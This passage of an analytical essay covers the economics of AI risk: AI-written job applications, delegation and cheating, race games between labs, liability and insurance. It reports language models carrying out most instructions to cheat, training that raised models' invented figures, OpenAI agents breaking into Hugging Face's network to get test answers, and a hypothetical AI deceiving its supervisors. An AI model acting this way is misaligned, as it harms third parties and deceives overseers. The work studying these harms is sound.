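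In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score how well each application fitted the job advertised, and measured effort by the time between opening the advertisement and applying. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer wrote better-tailored applications and were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. Employers therefore favoured better-tailored applications. Scoring one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the bid by about $26.

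By 2024 that figure had fallen to about $15, and the weight employers gave to each extra point of tailoring by roughly two-thirds. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time. Galdin and Silbert write in their abstract that employers valued tailoring before language models "but not after". That claim is stronger than their estimates support, since $15 is well above zero.

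They built a model of the market from the earlier data and removed the letters to see what a complete loss of the signal would do. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, but the total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%, because employers saved on wages roughly what they lost in quality. So the main harm is to able workers who can't show their ability. The simulation probably overstates the change up to 2024, when letters still carried some information. It also covers small coding jobs on one site, where an applicant's visible record reveals little about ability. Employers who can interview candidates have more information about ability.

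### Letting the machine do the cheating

In the third case, delegating to AI weakens the user's own restraint against cheating. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people watch ten die rolls and report the results. Each reported 1 paid one cent, each 2 paid two cents, and so on up to six. Some of the 597 participants reported for themselves. The others had to delegate the reports to a machine, and the researchers varied how participants gave it instructions.

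| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same figures among those who did. Köbis and his co-authors think people cheat more when they can avoid the discomfort of lying explicitly. A person who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while one who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. The dial makes the drop in honesty look somewhat steeper than it is, because the researchers counted anyone who set it even one notch away from accuracy as a partial cheat. But the results held when they changed the labels and when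 they measured the size of the lies instead of counting liars.

Replacing a human assistant with a machine removes a second person's conscience from the task. In two further studies, people wrote instructions for human and machine agents. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they earned more by complying. Four language models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in a task about evading tax that would have gone to the Red Cross. Newer models have replaced all four (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3), so those rates may not hold today. The findings about dials and rules are less likely to become outdated, because those studies used simple algorithms and measured human behaviour.

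Delegating to a machine doesn't always make people behave worse. In the die-roll task, participants who wrote instructions in plain language asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans. In the tax task, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income, slightly less than the 85.0% they wanted humans to declare. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation improved behavior in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. One possible reason is that setting up an agent in advance commits its owner to contribute, whereas in the die-roll task the machine mainly gave people an excuse to cheat.

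### Defaults, prices, disclosure and norms

A rule-maker who treats all of these problems as externalities will choose the wrong remedy for some of them. Prices suit the congested road. Suppose the road authority charges each car 3 for the motorway and splits the revenue equally between the two passengers. If both cars take the motorway, each passenger pays 3, gets 3 back and still ends up with 3. If one car moves to the coast, its passenger gets 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and the other gets 6 − 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, so both gain. The toll also helps with calibration. For the passenger who is late for her flight, staying in the jam is worth 6 and moving to the coast 5.5, so her car stays and the other one moves. The authority doesn't need to know who is in a hurry, but it does need the payoffs to be comparable in money, which would put a poor passenger with a flight to catch at a disadvantage.

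Something similar might work for crash rules. If residents of the imaginary town value their lives at $10 million each, the lower risk from owning a protective car is worth $100 a year to its owner. A yearly discount of more than $100 on cars that minimise deaths would persuade a buyer who decides by this calculation to switch. Unlike a mandate, the discount would leave the protective car on sale, so fewer people might put off buying a self-driving car.

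A flat charge on AI-written applications does much less good. Strong and weak applicants pay the same, so it can deter both or neither, but not only the weak ones. Employers need evidence that is harder for weak applicants to produce, such as a supervised work trial. In theory, even trials can backfire. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models a company that sells writing assistance to applicants who can also take a trial of limited length. When trials get longer, the seller may earn more by dropping strong applicants and helping weak ones imitate them, which can leave employers knowing less. Competition between sellers of the same tool restores full information in the model, but strong applicants may then have to produce so much more to stand out that the extra work outweighs what the tool saves. The paper doesn't estimate how common these outcomes are. A work trial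 is still the most direct remedy, and relying on work histories instead shuts out newcomers.

Defaults are most useful where the problem is a weakened conscience. After both doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants in the later studies by Köbis and colleagues said they would rather do it themselves in future, so making that the default would suit most people. A designer can also replace the profit dial with explicit rules, under which far more people were honest. Warnings to the machine helped less than one might hope. The most effective one forbade misreporting die rolls and came at the end of the user's instructions, so someone would have to write a new prohibition for every task. Defaults are weak against the other problems because people can get around them. An owner who wants a protective car will switch the setting back, and an applicant whose job site hides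 its writing tool will open a separate chatbot.

Disclosure has a similar limit. Freelancer.com could show employers which applicants used its AI tool, which they can't see now, but it can't identify text pasted in from elsewhere. Labelling every car with its crash rule would mainly help buyers find the ones that protect their passengers. Hidden delegation may also do less harm than people fear. In the experiments in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants handed 41% of their decisions to a language model when others couldn't tell, yet payoffs were no lower than when everyone knew they were dealing with a human. Disclosure looks more promising against delegated cheating if it means keeping a record of the user's instructions, because users who expect someone to read them can't plead ignorance as easily.

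The car surveys show that social approval alone is not enough, since most people already endorse the car that minimises deaths but still don't want to own it. The norm against lying was much stronger in the die-roll studies, where 95% of those reporting for themselves obeyed it for no reward. That norm is worth protecting, so payments and fines that could weaken it need care.

### When a fine becomes a price

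The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini showed in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that a fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. They recorded how often parents arrived late to collect their children from ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres began to fine parents 10 shekels for arriving more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine.

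One explanation is that the fine crowded out a moral motive. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now felt they were paying for a service. Another is that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and the fine showed them that the worst consequence was a small charge. A bigger fine would work if parents had only learned how small the penalty was. It might still reduce lateness if they had lost their guilt, but it would have to make up for that guilt, which had discouraged lateness without any fine.

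Other experiments suggest that payments work better when they are large enough and made in private. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave students a 50-question test. Unpaid students got about 28 answers right, those paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got about 23, and those paid one or three shekels got about 34. *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (2009), by Dan Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier, found that money made people work harder for charity in private but had little effect in public, where it made them look less generous. A charge can also work alongside a norm. When Ireland introduced a 15-cent levy on plastic bags in 2002, with a publicity campaign about litter, use of the bags fell by around 90%.

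The motorway toll is fairly safe by these standards, since drivers in a jam rarely see their choice of road as a moral matter. It still has to be large enough, because a toll of 1, shared equally, would not change either driver's route. The discount on cars that minimise deaths is riskier, because some buyers would see it as payment for endangering their children, and nobody has tested how they would respond. For delegated cheating, a small fine could be worse than none. Most people are honest without a fine when they would have to tell the lie themselves, and a user who sees the fine as the price of turning the dial has one less reason not to turn it.

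## Why competing companies take less care than they would all prefer

AI companies face social dilemmas too. Testing a model thoroughly takes time and money, and a rival that tests less can reach customers first. Suppose two companies are about to release models, and each can be careful or hasty. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both are hasty, neither gains a lead and both products are riskier, so each gets 1. A careful company facing a hasty one loses the market and gets 0. How hard the problem is to solve depends on what the hasty company gets in that case.

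| One company's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Hasty, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Hasty, in a stag hunt | 2 | 1 |

If that number is 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company gets 1 more from haste than from care whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to be hasty. If the number is 2, the game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one where both companies are careful and one where both are hasty.

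Trust is enough to solve the stag hunt. If a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it expects 3p from care and 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1 from haste, so care is better whenever p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, haste is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1, which is always 1 more than care. Even a company that is certain its rival will be careful does better by being hasty, so the payoffs have to change. A penalty of more than 1 on haste would make care the best choice whatever the rival does. A rule that only cut the payoff from haste against a careful rival from 4 to 2 would turn the game into a stag hunt, and the companies would still need to trust each other. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the other way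 round.

Repeated releases can change the payoffs without a regulator. Suppose there is a 50% chance of another round after each release, and each company either is always hasty or starts careful and turns hasty for good once its rival has been hasty. If both start careful, each expects a total of 6. If only one does, it expects 1 and its hasty rival expects 5. If both are always hasty, each expects 2. These totals form a stag hunt, in which each company does best by making the same choice as its rival. But the threat of turning hasty for good works only if companies can see each other's haste, and it fails if a single release could decide the contest.

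It isn't clear which game AI companies are playing. According to *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, 2026), they see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But assurance alone wouldn't solve a prisoner's dilemma. It would solve a stag hunt, in which each company is careful as long as the others are. In a podcast for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez (2026) describes a clause that OpenAI added to its safety framework in 2025, under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. This clause fits a stag hunt, but a company that would be hasty in any case could easily publish the same one.

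### A race with one winner

In the two games, a company is either careful or hasty. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose how careful to be. Their model has four steps:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
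3. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster.

The number e measures enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

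Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e. But a disaster also becomes more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so in equilibrium

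s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

When μ and the enmity e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. In the two-team case, halving the enmity would remove the danger.

When every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. If it leads by Δ and chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e) to the second team, where e is the enmity between teams, and overtaking is worth less than s − Δ. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no more than Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

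The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams (μ = 1, e = 1) | 5 teams (μ = 1, e = 1) | 2 teams (μ = 5, e = 0.5) | 5 teams (μ = 5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

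Ignorance about capability is safest because a team has no special reason to gamble if it doesn't know it is behind, or to hurry if it is leading and can't see a close rival. This is compatible with the stag hunt, where companies need to see their rivals' precautions, because the harmful information in the race is about capability. A company could in principle let outsiders check its safety tests without revealing how far ahead it is, though Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

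Some experimental evidence supports the idea that trailing players gamble. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people recruited online played as two companies that could see each other's progress and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The paper reports that falling behind led to unsafe choices. Players risked only their own prospects, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would also gamble with other people's.

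The results of the 2013 model depend on strong assumptions. There is one race with one prize, only the winner's precautions matter, and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, a disaster affects all the competitors equally. The payoffs don't include the public's losses. If being first is worth little, the pressure to cut corners mostly disappears, and Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers. Taking less care can also be better for society. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), regulators should encourage faster development instead of more precautions when a race is long and the risk is low.

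### When a disaster costs more than losing

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a rival it hates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. The preprint is by researchers at KU Leuven and elsewhere. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all economically relevant work). The preprint models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause to maximise safety. A state that pauses slows down but can still win.

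A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a disaster, both sides lose C, which can be far more than 1. The chance of disaster is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Two other numbers represent the gap in capability and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

In a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty (0.1 on the preprint's scale), the preprint's formulas reduce to two thresholds for C. Both depend on q, the rival's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. If C is at least 5.2q − 1, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses. If C is at least 19.7q − 1, pausing is also the best reply to a rival that races. For equal rivals, q is 0.5 and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The table compares these thresholds with those for a pair in which the leader would win 88% of the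 time.

| Cost of disaster (C) | Equal rivals | One rival well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race ("Preemption") | Both race ("Preemption") |
| 3 | Both race or both pause ("Trust") | Leader pauses, laggard races ("Subversion") |
| 5 | Both race or both pause ("Trust") | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |
| 10 | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |

Preemption is a prisoner's dilemma for equal rivals with a C of 1, and Trust is a stag hunt. So fear of a disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without a treaty or a fine. A pause also becomes stable at a lower level of harm when the winner gains less of an advantage, or when there is more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

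The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its 15% is an assumption based on surveys of researchers, who disagree widely. The preprint also assumes that both sides know C and agree on it. When the model is applied to companies, a company's C includes only what the company itself would lose. Human extinction would be as bad for its managers as for everyone else. But if its AI model helped criminals shut down hospitals, most of the loss would fall on patients, and the company could remain in a prisoner's dilemma even though the harm to society was enormous.

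### Training a model to please the audience

A company that trains a model on whatever wins customers can also end up with a less honest product without deciding to take less care. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real politicians and social media posts about real news stories, and were instructed to stay faithful to the facts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people, who each chose between two messages at a time. El and Zou trained each model on the messages the majority preferred. In another version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then looked for problems in messages about 1,024 new products, politicians or stories.

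The results below come from the version that used the comments. "Invented figures" are numbers that weren't in the source material. El and Zou call these disinformation.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
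| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. The clearest rise was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number with invented figures went from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. One post changed a death toll of "at least 78" to 80. The abstract gives the rise for Qwen's posts as 188.6% and the rise for Llama's sales pitches as 14.0%, but the second is only about three more deceptive pitches in a thousand. Three runs of the same check on the untrained Llama varied by more than that, from 1.8% to 2.5%.

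The simulated audiences limit the result. The personas came from a collection of fictional biographies that includes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with profiles of age, sex, education, income and place, the trained models still won more contests, and misrepresentation and populist language still increased. But invented figures in election messages no longer increased on average. Language models may also be poor substitutes for a varied public. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play an AI race game and found that they made more extreme choices than people did.

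El and Zou tested one model's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained version's pitches in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. This is good evidence that the gain in persuasion carries over to humans. It doesn't show that lying would be profitable in a real market, because nobody bought anything. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A real customer who received a plastic case could return it and leave a bad review, which the simulated customers couldn't do.

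### What rewards a careful company

Reviews and returns are part of the reason not to expect a race to the bottom. Drug companies also gain from being first to market, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, think the most plausible explanation is that unsafe drugs cost their makers more. Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous or pay less for them, courts award damages, and regulators can fine a company or keep its product off the market. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if lost sales and lawsuits reduced the payoff from haste by 2, it would fall from 4 to 2 against a careful rival and from 1 to −1 against a hasty one. Care would then be the best choice whatever the rival did.

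They also argue that these forces are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and often neither can its developer or a regulator. Rapid progress could outpace courts and lawmakers, and much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. In a column for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha uses this last point to dispute two chief executives' 2026 claim that customers abandon misaligned agents. When OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face that July, the victim was a third party, so customers' choices did not penalize OpenAI for the harm.

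Competition for staff might reward care even when customers don't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market-like forces push its rivals to copy them. As evidence, he writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. After a few candidates had done so, he reports, those companies "almost without fail" became much more interested in the practice.

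The logic is sound if the effect is large enough. Suppose that when one company is careful and the other hasty, staff move from the hasty company to the careful one, lowering the hasty company's payoff by 2 and raising its rival's by 2. A hasty company facing a careful one then gets 2 instead of 4, and a careful company facing a hasty one gets 2 instead of 0. Both companies would choose care, and after that neither would have an advantage in hiring. But Amodei's evidence doesn't establish the size of the effect. He names no practice and gives no figures, he has a stake in the conclusion, and greater interest in a practice doesn't mean that companies adopt it.

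The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that recruits' stated reasons are reliable, because someone who wants a job at a company that values cultural fit has a motive to praise its practices. This could give rivals a false impression of what matters to candidates, though he thinks the effects are usually good. His larger objection is that alongside the Race to the Top, Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence, which makes others race towards it too. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds that it still works to some extent from behind, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to lead.

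The 2013 race model gives a rough estimate of how much good a careful entrant would have to do to offset the risk it adds. With no information and with μ and e equal to 1, four teams face a 75% chance of disaster, and a fifth raises it to 80%. To bring it back to 75%, the newcomer would have to reduce enmity among all the teams from 1 to 0.8, or publish safety methods that made precautions slow teams down less, by an amount equivalent to raising μ from 1 to 1.25. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the newcomer speeds up the whole field, which is Mowshowitz's main concern.

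A company can also hurry to be first because it believes its rivals' precautions are worse than its own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this "benevolent preemption". Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Still, if several companies each believe they are the safest, at most one of them is right, but all of them will hurry.

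### Measuring whether customers pay for safety

Much of this disagreement depends on how customers behave, which researchers could measure with a method already used to study privacy. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), people chose between pairs of imaginary AI assistants whose prices and privacy features varied independently. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep the conversations out of training data.

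The same experiment could vary two safety features. One would protect the customer, for example by making the assistant less likely to leak their files. The other would protect strangers, for example by making the model less likely to help someone attack a hospital. The amount people would pay for the second feature would show how much of the externality the market already covers.

Answers about imaginary products can mislead, so researchers should also use real purchases. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked people for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random and sold it at cost to anyone who had bid at least that amount. The method is incentive-compatible because a bid can't change the price. In a similar study, researchers could show half of the participants the results of independent safety tests and compare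 the two groups' bids.

Estimates of demand for safer AI should count how many people refuse to buy as well as how much buyers offer. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay something for an AI service, but among those willing to pay, trust did not significantly predict the amount. Safety might therefore bring a company more customers without letting it charge a higher price. But the result is a correlation with trust in AI generally, and the study did not test how people respond to a safer product.

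The companies' own sales records would be the most useful data. After a safety failure at one company, a researcher could compare its cancellations and business renewals with those of its rivals over the same weeks, adjusting for new releases and price changes. Lost sales would deter haste only if they exceeded what the company had gained by it. The most important comparison would be between failures that hurt customers and failures that hurt other people. If customers leave when their own files leak but stay when a model attacks strangers, companies gain by protecting their users but can still profit from haste that endangers everyone else.

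## Making companies pay for harm: taxes, liability and insurance

If customers don't punish a company for harming strangers, the law can make it pay for the harm. One way is a Pigouvian tax, which the economist Arthur Pigou set out in 1920. It charges whoever creates an externality an amount equal to the expected harm to others, whether or not anything has gone wrong yet. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, charges for harm that has already happened. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. DT Next's *Product liability* compares strict liability to the rule for someone who keeps a tiger. If the tiger bites a neighbour, the owner pays, even if the tiger was well trained or kept in a strong cage.

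These rules require different information. A tax office must estimate in advance how likely each model is to cause harm, how bad the harm would be and how much the company's precautions reduce the risk. A court applying strict liability needs to know only whether the company's system caused the harm and how much damage it did. In a negligence case, the court must also establish what precautions the company took and decide which ones were reasonable.

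In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) uses this difference to argue against taxing AI risk. A carbon tax works because the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide is fairly well known and nobody can trace a flood to a particular polluter. With AI, he expects that officials can't easily estimate how much risk one training decision adds, but that courts can often trace a harm to a particular system and the people responsible for it.

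### When the company can't pay

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm to outsiders, and safeguards costing $8 million would cut the chance to 0.5%. The safeguards would reduce the expected harm from $20 million to $5 million. This $15 million reduction is more than they cost, so they are worth buying. The table shows what two companies would expect to pay, in millions of dollars, if a court would consider the safeguards part of reasonable care.

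| Rule | Company's assets | Cost without safeguards | Cost with safeguards | Does it buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Ample | 20 | 8 + 5 = 13 | Yes |
| Strict liability | 450 | 9 | 8 + 2.25 = 10.25 | No |
| Negligence | Ample | 20 | 8 | Yes |
| Negligence | 450 | 9 | 8 | Yes |

The smaller company can lose only the $450 million it has, so a 2% chance of disaster gives it an expected loss of $9 million instead of $20 million. It is judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause, so liability deters it too little. Under strict liability, safeguards that cost $8 million reduce its expected damages by only $6.75 million, from $9 million to $2.25 million. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so the safeguards save it the full $9 million, which is more than they cost.

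Negligence doesn't solve the problem for every company. In this example, a company has a financial reason to buy the safeguards only if its assets exceed about $533 million under strict liability, or $400 million under negligence. Below $400 million, neither rule works. Negligence also fails if the court doesn't know that the safeguards exist or considers them unusual, since a company without them then owes nothing. Weil argues that negligence encourages only well-established precautions, whereas strict liability also gives companies a reason to invent new ones.

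Another advantage of strict liability is that it affects how many risky things a company does as well as how carefully it does them. Economists call how much of a risky activity someone does the activity level. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) illustrates it with the number of miles a person drives, as opposed to how cautiously they drive each mile. Suppose a company with ample assets would earn $10 million from releasing the model, before paying for safeguards. The safeguards cost $8 million and leave an expected harm of $5 million, so the release makes society $3 million worse off. Under negligence, the company buys the safeguards, owes nothing for the remaining risk and earns $2 million, so it releases the model. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the remaining harm and would expect to lose $3 million, so it holds back.

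This advantage nearly disappears for the company with $450 million. Each release costs it 9 under strict liability and 8 under negligence, so the only additional releases that strict liability stops are those that would earn between 8 and 9. Under strict liability, the company goes ahead without safeguards if a release would earn more than 9. A tax would avoid this if the tax office could tell whether the company owes 20 or 5, because the company can afford to pay either amount in advance.

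The largest AI companies have far more than $450 million, so only a much bigger disaster would make them judgment-proof. Even then, limited liability means their shareholders could lose no more than they invested. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that limited liability is based on the assumption that insurance, regulation or some other arrangement deals with the harm a firm does to others. No fund could compensate for a catastrophe that killed most of the people entitled to payment.

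### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes charging companies for risking a catastrophe before one happens. Courts can't collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the company or destroys the legal system, but they can collect after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. After such an accident, he would have the company pay punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victims' losses, for the catastrophe it risked.

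In his example, an AI system runs a trial of a dangerous drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also decides that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is split among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

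With these figures, the developer pays for the full risk only if the smaller accident was certain to happen and reach a court. If a system this dangerous leads to a successful lawsuit one time in ten, the developer expects to pay only $200 million for a risk of $2 billion. The award would have to be ten times larger to make up for this. Weil acknowledges the more general problem that his proposal works badly if near misses are rare.

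American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks victims could seldom prove in AI cases. They are also reluctant to award a large multiple of the victims' losses, and in his example the multiple is 200. He wants courts or legislatures to change these rules because the awards would be meant to deter risks that compensation leaves out, whether or not the company was malicious.

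Critics can reasonably doubt that a jury could tell a 0.2% risk from a 0.02% one, a difference that would change the award tenfold. Weil replies that regulators face the same uncertainty when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a good reply to someone who prefers regulation, but a weaker defence of large awards, because a regulator can correct a rule that proves too strict, while a company can't recover a payment based on a bad guess.

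Companies may also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. The developer of the drug-trial system could train it never to deceive patients but leave it just as likely to deceive its supervisors about something else. Weil concedes that the cheapest way to prevent ordinary harm may do little to prevent catastrophe, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. Courts could limit the problem by reserving the largest awards for accidents whose underlying cause could also produce a catastrophe.

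### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model, which the company was testing with some safety restrictions reduced. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that one agent obtained an access key and moved deeper into Hugging Face's network. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) described the reported loss of data as fairly benign because the agents had taken answers to a test of hacking skill.

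This looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind. The agents did something criminal nobody had asked them to do, and the same behaviour could have done far more damage in a hospital's network. But his proposal only works if the victim sues, and Hugging Face didn't want to. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that a firm of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long lawsuits against the largest AI developers, as the Russian site iXBT reported in *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to develop defences, and for complete records of what the agents had done.

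On 29 September, another party, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). Such an order might prevent future harm, but it wouldn't charge OpenAI for the risk it has already created.

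If Hugging Face sued, it would have to show recklessness to win punitive damages under the usual rule. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards, as Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If a court found this true, it would help a claim of recklessness. Jacobs notes that some security researchers instead blame human error in setting up the test environment, which might be careless rather than reckless.

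The cause also affects how large a catastrophic risk the jury should assume. If the agents would attack any system that kept them from a high score, the incident is evidence of a danger that better isolation would contain but not remove. If the main fault was one wrong setting, the risk may have been smaller and easier to fix. Suppose the worst plausible outcome was a harm of $100 billion. A jury that put its probability at 0.1% would award $100 million, the same as the value of the computing power Delangue requested. At 0.01% the award would be $10 million, and at 1% it would be $1 billion. A jury couldn't work out which figure is right from the modest damage to Hugging Face.

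The incident also casts some doubt on Weil's assumption that courts can trace AI harms to their source. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't realise it was responsible until nearly a week after the breach, when Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. A victim with less technical skill might never have found out who attacked it. Suppose victims in the worked example identify the responsible company only half the time. Under strict liability, a company with ample assets then expects to pay 10 without safeguards and 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 with them, so it skips the safeguards. A company that may not be identified, like one that can't pay, has less reason to adopt safeguards, which is one reason to fine companies that hide information about accidents.

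### How an insurer prices care

Liability insurance could turn the risk of a lawsuit into a regular premium. An insurer liable for the whole $1,000 million would charge about $20 million for a model without safeguards and $5 million for one with them, ignoring its own costs and profit. The company with $450 million in assets would then pay $20 million without safeguards or $13 million with them, including the cost of the safeguards, so it would choose to have them.

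However, it wouldn't buy the insurance voluntarily, because without insurance it expects to lose only 9 under strict liability. Weil therefore wants legislation that requires developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer couldn't deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough of their own money. Insurance also depends on liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) stress in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, since a company that will never owe anything has nothing to insure.

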